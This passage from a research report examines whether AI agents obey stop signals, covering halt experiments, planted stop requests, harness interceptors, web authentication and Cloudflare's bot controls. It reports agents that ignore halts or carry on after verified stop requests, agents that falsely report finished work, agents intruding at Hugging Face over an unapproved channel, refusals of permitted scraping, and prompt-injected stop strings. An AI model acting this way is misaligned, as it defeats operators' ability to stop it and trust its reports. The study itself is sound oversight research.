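That explanation is sometimes correct about robots.txt, because 1,024 of the sites banned scraping only in their terms of service. An agent that obeyed every robots.txt ban and ignored all terms of service would have held back on the other 602 sites, or 37% of the total. Only Claude Opus 4.6 held back more often, at 41.5%, while the other five models ranged from 5% to 17%. Those five must therefore have ignored many robots.txt bans too. But Imperial and colleagues count a robots.txt file as a ban if it names an AI crawler such as ClaudeBot,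 and an agent fetching one page for a user could reasonably decide that such a rule doesn't apply to it.

Putting the rules in the prompt worked much better. When the prompt included the full text of both documents, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all complied on more than 70% of the sites. Whether agents obey a stop signal may likewise depend heavily on where the harness puts it.

An agent that refuses to scrape prohibited sites can also refuse to scrape permitted ones. When the prompt told Claude to ignore the sites' rules, it refused on 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping and on 98.5% of those that didn't. It was apparently reacting to the suspicious instruction rather than to any site's policy. Human volunteers who faced a similar choice, with no mention of rules, didn't distinguish much between the two groups either, declining to scrape 49% of the prohibited sites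 and 39% of the permitted ones.

### A halt in the middle of a task

In Munirathinam's second experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest programs and then write a summary. The agent received a "halt" signal after its first or second command. The signal appeared in the command's output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

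Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials. After the halt, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, most of what remained of the check. The delivery method affected only whether they noticed the halt. They mentioned it in none of the 20 trials where it appeared in command output and in all 20 where it appeared in the conversation. In the conversation trials, they tended to finish the job and then report that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology.

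An agent that misses a stop signal needs a different remedy from one that disobeys it. If an agent overlooks the signal among figures about memory use, its developer can have the harness present the signal as an instruction. That won't help if the agent reads and understands the signal but finishes the task anyway. Such an agent needs different training, or a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

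Munirathinam scores strictly, counting an agent as a failure even if it runs only two more harmless commands and then reports the halt. The specification supports this, since under it unfinished work is not a reason to continue. But the experiment can't show whether an agent that finishes a disk check after being told to halt would stop if the remaining steps involved deleting files.

In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and mentioned the halt in 19, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. When there was no halt, Gemini completed the check in all ten trials, so it wasn't simply finishing early.

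Munirathinam concludes that cooperative signals are weaker mid-task than at login. This clearly holds for the two OpenAI models, but Gemini complied more often mid-task, stopping in 16 of 20 trials, than at login, where it withdrew in 11 of 20. The tasks differed and the gap could be chance, but Gemini's results don't support the general claim. Anthropic's models offer some indirect support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew at login, while the later Claude Sonnet 5 stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials when told to halt during a simulated task.

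All four experiments come from a single-author preprint. Munirathinam ran the login and halt tests on one server with short, read-only tasks, and calls the measurements pilot-scale. The results are convincing evidence that models differ, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

### Tests on models from 2026

No independent team appears to have repeated the Recuse experiments, but researchers have run similar tests on newer models. The most extensive is by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of agents doing programming and command-line work, cut each one short, inserted a request to stop and recorded how a model responded. The instructions identified the agent's trusted operator, and the agent could ask the harness to check the request's cryptographic signature.

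Across 63,000 trials with seven models, agents nearly always stopped when told to. They failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on a set of bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The failure rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were at most 0.3% on each of the three. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, but this probably doesn't explain the results. Two other models judged the transcripts and found the developer sessions harder to recognise as tests, yet agents stopped about as reliably in those sessions.

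These results contrast sharply with GPT-4o's record, but the requests weren't equivalent. Agents in this study were told in advance that their operator might stop them and how to verify the request. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and the description of a trusted operator, most models more often failed to stop. A server that sends a stop signal to a stranger's agent is in an even weaker position, because it isn't the agent's operator.

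A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to that situation. Biyani and colleagues planted an unsigned stop request in files and query results that agents read during command-line tasks. This is roughly how a Recuse "halt" reaches an agent, except that the planted request claimed to come from a human overseer. The table compares the three kinds of request on command-line tasks:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped on a request planted in task data |
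|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues treat a stop in the last column as a failure, because an attacker could have planted the request. Munirathinam would count it as compliance. By that standard, the seven models complied in 64 of 224 trials (29%), with a Gemini model again complying most often.

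Claude Fable 5 stopped every time its operator sent a stop request that it could verify, but only once in 32 trials when the request was in the data. An agent's obedience to its operator is therefore a poor guide to whether it will obey anyone else. Its developer may want it to ignore requests in data, since an agent that follows instructions in any file it opens is easy to hijack. If developers keep training agents to ignore such instructions, unsigned stop signals from websites may become less effective.

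A valid signature doesn't guarantee a stop either. In the developer sessions, 61% of the responses that failed to stop came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents said they were putting the task first or had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 read in one request that its budget was almost spent, it treated the request as a reason to work faster. The stated reason for a stop evidently matters, but Munirathinam tested only an unexplained request from an operator, not the more urgent reasons in the Recuse format.

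Biyani and colleagues measured only an agent's immediate response and blocked any commands it tried to run, so their results don't show whether a stopped agent would have stayed stopped. All their tasks involved software. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks on websites, in which users added to, revised or withdrew part of a request. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. An agent told to abandon part of a job could likewise keep working on that part.

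A new release can also change how a model responds. Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, offered twelve models a choice between taking imaginary marshmallows and waiting. In one version, a model would receive 15 marshmallows if it started taking them at once and 3 if it waited, but the user ordered it to wait. Claude Opus 4.6 waited in 1 of 20 trials, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, waited in all 20. The choice was only a word in a reply, with no tools or real consequences, so the result is weak evidence about working agents. Still, it suggests that operators should retest whenever they switch models.

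### Moving the decision into the harness

Munirathinam's fourth experiment also tested a stop that doesn't depend on the model. An agent normally works in a loop in which the harness returns the result of each tool call and the model then decides what to do next. Munirathinam added an interceptor, code that searches each result for the Recuse marker. If it finds a "halt", the harness ends the loop before the model gets another turn.

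Agents built on six models stopped in all 120 trials of a simulated task with the interceptor, but in only 28 of 120 (23%) without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those 28 stops. Without the interceptor, the agents took a total of 195 actions after receiving the halt signal.

The interceptor's design guarantees the perfect score, as Munirathinam points out. Once the interceptor finds the marker, the model can't request another action, so no number of these trials can show whether it would have stopped on its own. The 120 trials did check that the code worked with six real models, including when a model requested several tool calls at once. The interceptor also ended none of the 60 trials in which nobody had sent a halt.

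That record doesn't rule out false alarms in ordinary use. An agent asked to summarise the Recuse specification would probably read example signals in the text, and a simple search for the marker could match them and stop the agent. Anyone who can write to a file the agent reads could shut it down the same way.

The interceptor also covers only the loop it wraps, so it wouldn't by itself stop sub-agents running in separate processes. An immediate cutoff gives the agent no turn to reach a safe state. This doesn't matter for a disk check, but another program might have to clean up a half-finished database migration.

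An interceptor makes an agent behave more like a crawler, because its code either checks for the signal or doesn't. The model can't override this enforced stop. But the operator chooses whether to install the interceptor, as with the mechanical checks for agent-permissions.json, and a server's owner can't add one to a visiting agent's harness.

### Stopping a misused agent from a web page

Operators who send agents to do harm are unlikely to install an interceptor. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) present KillBench, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can halt such an agent anyway. They have since updated it with newer models. KillBench runs 550 harmful requests on test websites, covering tasks such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a site for vulnerabilities. The stop message appears on the second page the agent opens.

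Some agents refuse harmful requests before they see any message, so Lee and colleagues exclude those refusals when they calculate the halt rate. For example, GPT-5.2 refused 26.7% of the requests before seeing a legal notice and halted at the notice in another 53.8%. Its halt rate for the notice is therefore 53.8 ÷ (100 − 26.7), or about 73%.

The legal notice cites computer-misuse laws and says that only people may use the site. Lee and colleagues compared it with a handwritten command to stop and with a message that an automated search had refined using other models:

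| Model | Legal notice | Handwritten command | Refined message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 97% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28% | 89% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 14% | 45% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 20% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, safety training stripped | 0.2% | 36% | 39% |

The last model is a publicly available version altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. The legal notice had almost no effect on it, but the other two messages still stopped it more than a third of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the alteration removed the model's tendency to comply with the law but not its tendency to follow instructions on a page. However, the notice also directly tells AI agents to stop, so it doesn't test the effect of legal language alone.

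An operator can make all of these messages less effective by telling the agent in advance to ignore stop messages on web pages. When Lee and colleagues gave agents this instruction, GPT-5.2's halt rate for the legal notice fell from 73% to 18%, and Grok 4.3's fell from 28% to 4%. Someone who plans to misuse an agent can easily add such an instruction.

The halt rates also don't measure how many harmful tasks a message prevents, because GPT-5.2 ran only 38% of the harmful tasks to the end even with no message. With the legal notice, the standard version of the agent ran 18% to the end, a reduction of about 20 percentage points. That comparison is rough, because Lee and colleagues ran each condition once and the baseline may average over several types of agent. The halt rates are also closer to an upper limit than to what a website should expect, because the benchmark guarantees that the agent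 receives the message. A real agent might never open the right page or might drop the text before the model reads it.

All the messages also disrupted agents that were doing nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 250 harmless tasks. It completed 78.66% of them when the pages contained no stop message, but only 22% with the refined message, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the handwritten command. They ran this test on only one model, but the drops are so large that repeating the runs would hardly change the results for GPT-5.2.

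The legal notice bans every automated visitor, so a helpful agent that leaves after reading it is complying. But the notice stopped nearly all of GPT-5.2's harmless work, while most of the misused agents that had orders to ignore stop messages continued past it. This supports the critics' objection that voluntary signals work best on agents that seldom need stopping.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a site could reduce the disruption by putting the message only where an agent can do serious damage, such as on payment pages or tools for exporting data in bulk. Agents could then read the rest of the site without interruption, but an agent that a customer sent to pay a bill would still turn back.

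## Does crawler behaviour predict behaviour in an emergency?

Crawlers' three-decade record with robots.txt could be too pessimistic or too optimistic a guide to whether AI agents would obey an emergency stop. As with a crawler and a "Disallow" line, an agent's obedience depends on whether somebody has installed a working check. But it also depends on the language model, how much work the agent would have to abandon, and whether the halt reaches everything the agent has started.

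### Why agents might comply more often than crawlers

Operators have a stronger incentive to ignore robots.txt than to ignore an emergency notice. A crawler that ignores robots.txt can make millions of requests for closed pages, collecting material for training or for answering questions, with little risk on any one request. An operator whose agent ignored an emergency notice would gain one finished task and might have to explain itself to customers, reporters and regulators.

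Companies sometimes follow rare, public requests even when doing so is costly. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Perez notes that the company complied under protest and that the delay rested on voluntary agreements. But a government is much more powerful than an ordinary website.

Much of the recorded disobedience is also a dispute about which requests robots.txt covers. A company that exempts user-requested fetches from robots.txt can still accept a halt addressed to agents. Other companies have published no policy. Munirathinam cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only 6 of 30 deployed agents came with a statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt. A clear emergency standard would settle some of these questions, though an operator could still claim that a notice was meant for somebody else's agent.

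Operators also have a reason to want their own runaway agents stopped. A crawler that takes pages robots.txt disallows may be doing what its operator wants, but OpenAI gained nothing from the intrusion at Hugging Face. A stop signal from someone outside the company could have alerted it to the problem.

However, an operator has to arrange this in advance. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, so its willingness to stop them didn't help during that time. In an emergency, an agent runs whatever check its developer installed months earlier, when nothing was wrong and the check seemed like extra work. Most of the small developers in Liu and colleagues' test had apparently never thought about robots.txt, and a signal that almost never appears would be even easier to forget. The robots.txt record is good evidence about this kind of neglect.

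### Why they might comply less often

A crawler that obeys a "Disallow" line loses a page and moves on to the next address, whereas an agent that obeys a halt gives up the whole task, perhaps when it has nearly finished, and leaves its user with an incomplete result. Bots in Duke University's logs complied less with stricter crawling rules, even though obeying them meant only skipping pages or crawling more slowly.

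The agents that most need stopping are also unlikely to be typical. When Lee and colleagues told misused agents in advance to ignore stop messages on web pages, even the most effective message halted only about 16% of them on average. An overall compliance rate can hide such a group. Suppose 950 harmless agents and 50 misused agents visit a site, and 90% of the harmless agents and 16% of the misused ones obey a stop signal. Overall compliance would be 86%, but 42 of the 50 misused agents would keep working.

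Emergencies also leave less time to respond than crawling disputes do. A compliant crawler may use an old copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours. An agent that checked for stop notices only that often, and acted every ten seconds, would take 8,640 actions between checks. If the owner posted a notice at a random time between checks, the agent would take 4,320 more actions on average before seeing it. OpenAI's new monitoring procedure is faster, but it gives staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and the agent could take 180 actions in that time.

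Perez cites a study in which a simple automatic monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At ten seconds a step, that is 37 seconds, which is enough time for software to act but probably not for a person to read the alert and decide. A mid-task halt placed in the output of the agent's next command would arrive in time, but it would work only if the agent obeyed it.

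### What a compliance rate leaves running

A stop that works most of the time can still fail badly with many agents. In Munirathinam's login tests, four models withdrew in 82.5% of trials. At that rate, 1,000 agents would leave 175 running on average. The outcome also depends on whether the agents respond independently or all alike. These figures are illustrative:

| Situation | Independent responses | Identical responses |
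|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, each 82.5% likely to stop: average number left running | 175 | 175 |
| The same 1,000 agents: chance that none stops | Practically zero | 17.5% |
| Six linked agents, each 80% likely to stop: chance that all stop | 26% | 80% |

If the agents responded independently, the number left running would nearly always be between 150 and 200, but if they all responded identically, it would be either zero or 1,000. A site operator who could block 200 agents but not 1,000 would much prefer independent responses.

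Identical responses are better for the six linked agents because, if they share a job, a single agent that carries on may be enough to do the damage. If each agent independently has an 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all six stop is about 26% (0.8⁶). For a 95% chance that all six stop, each would have to stop more than 99% of the time.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Agents built on one model share its training, so they may all misread the same notice. But copies of a model don't always respond alike. Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 11 of 20 trials of the same kind of task, and about 700 of 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents can also influence one another. Perez reports that those 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board OpenAI had not approved. One agent's reason for ignoring a halt could spread in the same way.

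Agents that share software respond to stop signals in nearly the same way. If every agent runs the same interceptor, they should all stop when it recognises a signal, but a single bug in it could leave them all running.

Even when compliance is very high, some agents in a large group are likely to carry on after a stop signal. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, the most reliable models failed to stop for their own operator in at most 0.3% of trials. If 1,200 agents each had a 0.3% failure rate, an average of 3.6 would carry on. If they also responded independently, the chance that all of them stopped would be about 3%.

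All these figures hold only if every agent sees the signal. If only 60% of agents open the page that carries the notice and 82.5% of those obey it, fewer than half stop (0.6 × 0.825 = 49.5%).

### Stopping work already under way

The six linked agents might be an orchestrator, which divides up a job, and five sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator tells its sub-agents to shut down when it does. The Recuse Signal's ban on further commands makes this awkward. Its specification allows a final step to leave things in a safe state, and would be clearer if that step explicitly included a stop message to sub-agents.

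Stopping only some agents can be worse than stopping none. Suppose one agent copies a database, another checks the copies, and a third deletes the originals. If only the checker obeys the halt, the third agent may delete originals whose copies haven't been checked.

Work can also continue after a stop command when no model disobeys. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, without connecting a language model. In one test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was working. In all six frameworks, some of the tool's effects still occurred after the cancellation had apparently succeeded. In the Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that the cancellation didn't interrupt. Khan considers the damage from this fault limited because usually only the action already in progress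 finishes.

Khan found a more serious gap in pauses. Five of the frameworks let an operator hold an action until a person approves it. In all five, other actions in the same step could run during the pause, so a person who rejected the plan might find part of it already done. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph, all 577 actions due in the same step as the approval ran during the pause, but none of the 694 due in later steps did.

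Some frameworks offer even less control. According to *Airlock* (2026), agents in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel that have already received messages keep running after a cancellation. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and iterations.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a complete stop as one in which no new tool starts, the helpers stop and report who stopped them, and the harness withdraws any open requests for approval. If a request stayed open, a person could approve it an hour later and restart part of the halted work. The harness tested in the paper met these requirements but still had faults. For example, killing a run at the wrong moment during start-up could leave its command running.

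An agent's report that everything has stopped is weak evidence that it has. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing and attacking agents that could use email, chat and a command line. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

Limits set in advance can contain sub-agents that miss a stop signal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that sub-agents should shut down automatically after a fixed time and that platforms should cap how many can run at once. With a 15-minute limit, a sub-agent that acts every ten seconds could take at most 90 more actions after missing the signal. The robots.txt record offers no evidence about missed stop signals or these limits, because a crawler that stays out of a directory has no work in progress there.

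### False and hostile stops

If every agent obeyed any stop signal it read, anyone who could put text in front of an agent could halt its work. Something similar happened with Claude. Anthropic had documented a string that made the model refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Nick Frichette, writing on the site Hacking the Cloud, showed that the string also worked when an outsider planted it in material Claude would read, such as a support ticket or a log file. Later requests also failed until the software removed the string from the conversation's history. The article is now labelled "deprecated", so the trick probably no longer works.

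A site owner could use the same string as an improvised stop signal. In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr put the string on web pages and found that Claude ended conversations in which it read those pages. But Claude often used a cached copy when it said it was downloading a page, and the string worked only in certain parts of a page. So a signal that a model reliably obeys can still fail if the model doesn't receive it.

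Claude could not tell from the string whether a site owner wanted it to leave or an attacker wanted to disrupt another company's service. Most stop signals from strangers have the same problem, because a genuine request to stop looks to the agent like an injected instruction.

In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, someone who didn't own an agent planted instructions that led it to try to shut down other agents. False stop signals could also reach helper agents through the same channels as genuine ones.

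Training agents to obey stop signals more readily makes forgery a bigger problem. Suppose an agent meets one genuine stop signal and 20 forged ones in a year. If it obeys 30% of them at random, it loses about six tasks to forgeries and will probably miss the genuine signal. If it obeys all of them, it stops when it should but loses 20 tasks. Forgery would also become more attractive, so forged signals would probably become more common. Developers might then teach their agents to ignore all stop signals, including genuine ones.

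A genuine signal can also do more harm than good if it stops every agent that reads it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents on a site are misused. At the rates Lee and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, their refined message would stop about eight of them and make roughly 560 harmless tasks fail. That many failures might be acceptable during a serious attack, but not from a permanent notice.

False stops are also a problem for escalators, though a milder one. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks that could make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. London instead fines people who activate an emergency system without reasonable cause, although it can be hard to prove who pressed a button that anyone could reach. Still, a prankster has to be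 in the station and can stop only one escalator at a time, whereas someone can post a false stop signal for AI agents on thousands of pages from anywhere.

### What authentication would and would not fix

Authentication would let an agent check who sent a stop signal. A digital signature, for example, shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. If the signature also covered the label and expiry time that the Recuse format allows, an agent could reject an old signal that somebody had copied and resent. Text in a comment or support ticket could no longer halt an agent, and investigators could trace an abusive stop to the key that signed it. Lee and colleagues regard their own stop messages as a stopgap until sites have an authenticated way to give agents instructions.

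A valid signature doesn't show that the sender is right. A retailer could sign a stop signal out of self-interest, and a careful site owner could mistake a harmless agent for an intruder. A signature also doesn't show whether the sender has any authority beyond its own site.

Authentication also fails if the wrong party gets the key. OpenAI's agents obtained several credentials at Hugging Face. If one had been a key for signing stop signals, the intruders might have been able to halt the AI agents Hugging Face was using to defend itself.

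A scheme with many independent senders needs a way for agents to learn whose keys to trust, and someone has to remove stolen keys quickly. Even then, a model may ignore a stop it has identified as genuine, as some did in the tests by Biyani and colleagues.

Agents could treat signed and unsigned signals differently. An unsigned notice might be enough to make an agent leave one server, because a false notice would stop only the part of the task that needed that server. An order to abandon the whole task, or to halt other agents, would require a signature from someone the operator had agreed to obey. A small site could then protect itself without being able to stop work elsewhere.

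### Evidence that would test the comparison

Researchers could test whether the companies whose programs follow robots.txt also have the agents that stop most readily. The little evidence so far, on Anthropic and Google, suggests otherwise. Anthropic has the stricter robots.txt policy for fetches that users request, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the stop requests that Biyani and colleagues planted in task data far more often than Claude Fable 5 did. This comparison is far from conclusive because it sets written policies for fetchers against a small experiment on models. It does suggest that a company's crawling policy does little to predict how its models respond to strangers.

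A second test would vary how much work an agent loses by stopping. Researchers could send the same halt signal when an agent has done a tenth of its task and when it has done nine-tenths. If agents stopped equally often at both points, it would matter less that a crawler obeying robots.txt loses only a page while a halted agent may lose a whole task, and data on crawler compliance would be more useful for predicting whether agents will halt. If agents stopped much less often near the end, the crawler data would be a poor guide to mid-task halts.

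It would also help to know why agents fail to stop. Robots.txt is a close precedent if most failures occur because the harness never checks for a signal, but a weak one if agents read the signal and carry on.

Operators could learn more from unannounced drills on harmless jobs involving several agents. An outside party would send both genuine and forged stop signals, then count every action the agents and their helpers took afterwards. If nearly all the agents obeyed the genuine signals and ignored the forged ones, the robots.txt record would look too pessimistic, but if helpers kept working or forged signals succeeded, it would look too optimistic. Even good results would reveal little about deliberately misused agents, because their operators are unlikely to volunteer for a drill.

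## Blocking and identity checks as backing for a stop signal

The operator of a misused agent can ignore every stop signal, but the agent still needs things that other people can refuse to supply. It has to request each page from a server, and it usually also needs a password, a rented computer or a company's model.

### From a request to a refusal

Suppose a site's robots.txt asks ExampleBot to stay out of /archive/, but ExampleBot requests a page there anyway. If the site uses a CDN, the request reaches the CDN first. The CDN works out who the visitor probably is from the name in the request, the network address, any signature and the visitor's behaviour. It then checks whether the site's owner has set a rule for that visitor or its category. If the rule forbids the page, the CDN returns an error such as "403 Forbidden", and the site's own server never receives the request. A site without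 a CDN can run the same check on its own server.

The CDN can also set a CAPTCHA, send a decoy page or, as Bandara and colleagues prefer, only limit how fast the agent works.

In December 2024, Cloudflare introduced Robotcop, which turned robots.txt rules into firewall rules, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. Cloudflare then checked each request against ExampleBot's "Disallow" line, so enforcement no longer depended on the bot's compliance.

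But the rule works only if the CDN recognises ExampleBot. If the crawler identifies itself as Chrome and browses as a person would, it may get the page. It can also bypass the CDN if it has the address of the site's own server, unless the owner has set that server to accept connections only from the CDN.

### Names, addresses and signatures

A site can identify an automated visitor in three main ways:

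| Evidence | How the site checks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Compares the name with a list | Any program can send any name |
| Published address range | Checks whether the request came from an address the operator lists | Many operators publish no list, and unrelated programs may share an address |
| Cryptographic signature | Verifies it with the operator's public key | Only cooperating agents sign, and a thief can use a stolen key |

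An IP address is harder to fake than a name because the server sends its reply to that address, so an impostor using someone else's would not receive the page. But an agent in a user's own browser has the user's home IP address, and a cloud browser service may send many customers' requests from the same machines. This sharing of machines was part of the dispute over Perplexity.

Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the IETF, uses signatures instead. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing parts of a web request. Suppose a company called ExampleAgent wants a shop to recognise its shopping agent. The company generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its website.

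When the agent requests a page, its software assembles a short text that includes the shop's host name, the location of the key file, the current time and an expiry time. It signs that text with the private key. The request then carries these two lines, shortened here, plus a third that gives the location of the key file:

```
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1793620800;expires=1793621100;
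  keyid="Xq3...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB7t...:
```

The first line lists what the signature covers. "@authority" is the shop's host name, and "signature-agent" is the location of the key file. The two times are in seconds, so this signature lasts five minutes. The "keyid" field identifies the right key if the file holds several.

The shop's CDN downloads the key file, or uses a copy it already has, and finds the matching public key. It then rebuilds the text that ExampleAgent should have signed and checks the signature against it. If someone had copied the signature onto a request to a different shop, the host name would differ and the check would fail. If the check succeeds and the signature hasn't expired, the CDN can apply the shop's rule for ExampleAgent. Cloudflare keeps a list of agents it recognises by such signatures.

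The signature in this example doesn't cover the page's path, so anyone who captured the request could reuse the signature for other pages at the same shop until it expired. ExampleAgent can prevent this by also signing a one-time number, if the CDN keeps a record of the numbers already used.

A signature also identifies a company without showing who is instructing its agent. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement of new bot controls, Lee and Becker point out that one platform may run automated tasks for thousands of customers. A site may trust the platform but not every customer. They propose adding a line to the request to name the operator behind it, and intermediaries would pass that line along. A site would still have to trust the intermediary to give the right name.

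The larger problem is that a site can infer almost nothing from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. A site that refused all unsigned visitors would lose nearly all its human readers. A harmful agent can therefore omit the signature and try to pass as a person. Signatures help sites admit known agents but do little to expose agents that hide. Lee and Becker concede that their system of trust may not extend beyond users who can accept being identifiable.

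### What blockers stopped in tests

Many popular sites already block AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites of October 2024 with an ordinary Chrome user-agent string, then again with the names of two Anthropic crawlers. They chose those names because Anthropic did not publish its crawlers' addresses at the time, so a site that blocked them was probably identifying them by name. If the second visit produced an error or a block page, they counted the site as blocking AI crawlers.

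The researchers found blocks on 1,433 sites, or 14%. They drew no conclusion about another 1,487 sites, which refused their software even when it identified itself as Chrome. Excluding those sites, about 17% had blocks. Only 35 of the 1,433 sites also restricted the two crawlers by name in robots.txt, so most owners who blocked the crawlers had not first asked them to stay out.

Liu and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's "Block AI Bots" option, which let site owners block AI crawlers with one click. Cloudflare did not document which crawlers the option covered, so the researchers sent requests to their own site under about 600 user agent names, with the option off and then on. It blocked 17 AI user agents but let through others, including Apple's Applebot and OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot.

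Google and Apple each used one crawler for both search and AI training, so blocking it could remove a site from search results. An owner who objected only to training still had to disallow Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended in robots.txt and rely on the company to honour it.

These tests show that blockers can refuse a visitor that gives a listed name, whether or not it would have obeyed robots.txt. They don't show how well blockers catch a visitor that gives a false name, which is the harder task in an emergency.

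### Cloudflare's move from tracking to sanctions

Cloudflare has since made it riskier for operators to break a site's rules. In October 2025, it introduced a report for site owners on crawlers that request disallowed paths (*New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance*). The report lists each crawler's name and operator, the path it requested, the robots.txt line it broke and the number of violations. It doesn't block crawlers, so an owner who wants to stop one still has to block it separately.

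Until July 2026, Cloudflare allowed all bots with its "Verified" label by default. Now the label only makes a bot eligible for access, and the site's settings for search, training and agents determine whether the bot is allowed. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. To earn the label, an operator must represent its bot honestly and not abuse the access it receives. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* adds that a Verified bot obeys robots.txt, a stricter condition than Lee and Becker describe.

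A bot that abuses a site's published limits on reusing content loses its trusted status with Cloudflare. Lee and Becker call the prospect of this loss "a deterrent with teeth", because more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare. The company had already removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots in 2025. Losing trusted status is a stronger sanction than bad publicity, but it matters little to an operator that never wanted Cloudflare to recognise its agent.

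Cloudflare also planned to make its training blocks cover crawlers that serve both search and training from 15 September. That would have shut Googlebot out of many sites. In August, Lee, in *Say it once*, set out conditions under which such a crawler could keep its search access. By the launch, described in Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), the company had a new label, "Accountable", for operators that met or promised to meet them. The options for AI training now work like this:

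| Owner's setting | Crawlers used only for training | Accountable crawlers used for search and training | Other crawlers used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Allowed for search, and asked not to train | Blocked |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, even for search | Blocked |

To earn Cloudflare's Accountable label, an operator must let sites opt out of training through robots.txt or a similar standard, and let them opt out of AI summaries. It must also show owners how it uses individual pages, and confirm publicly that opting out of training won't hurt a site's ranking in ordinary search. Apple, Google and Microsoft have the label, but Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* reports that Microsoft won't support a no-training preference in robots.txt until early 2027, although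 it already offers an opt-out through a tag on each page. Cloudflare therefore grants the label for some promised changes as well as for current compliance.

The final policy on defaults was also milder than the July plan, which would have had new sites block training bots and agents on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare now recommends that new sites with advertising disallow training and block agents on those pages. It recommends that all other new sites allow search, training and agents. These recommendations protect advertising income and have little to do with how much damage an agent could do. A hospital's appointment system, for example, carries no advertisements, so it would admit agents.

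Lee reports that when a site's robots.txt forbids a crawler but the firewall lets it in, some crawlers treat the contradiction as grounds to ignore the file. Cloudflare now offers to write the robots.txt rules from the owner's blocking settings so that the two agree. This part of the policy would transfer well to stop signals, because a site that posted a stop notice while still accepting an agent's commands would give the agent the same excuse to ignore it.

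### When browsers could not check a certificate

Browsers have already faced a stop signal that failed during attacks. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site, and a browser checks it before opening a secure connection. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. Browsers then need to learn of the revocation, because the certificate otherwise looks valid until it expires.

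For years, browsers often asked the issuer's server whether a site's certificate had been revoked. Sometimes no answer came, perhaps because the server was overloaded or because a hotel's Wi-Fi blocked all traffic until the guest logged in. Most browsers loaded the page anyway, because otherwise a breakdown at one issuer could have cut people off from thousands of sites.

Accepting a certificate without an answer from its issuer did little harm on an ordinary day. But to use a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then also block the browser's question to the issuer, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the certificate. In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome's security, compared this kind of check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

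Browser makers responded by distributing lists of revoked certificates. Google sends a list to Chrome, and Mozilla sends its own data to Firefox. The browser can then reject a listed certificate without contacting an outside server when it connects. An attacker can still block updates, but can't remove entries the browser already holds. Chrome's list has covered only some revoked certificates, though, so Google decides which ones are urgent enough to include.

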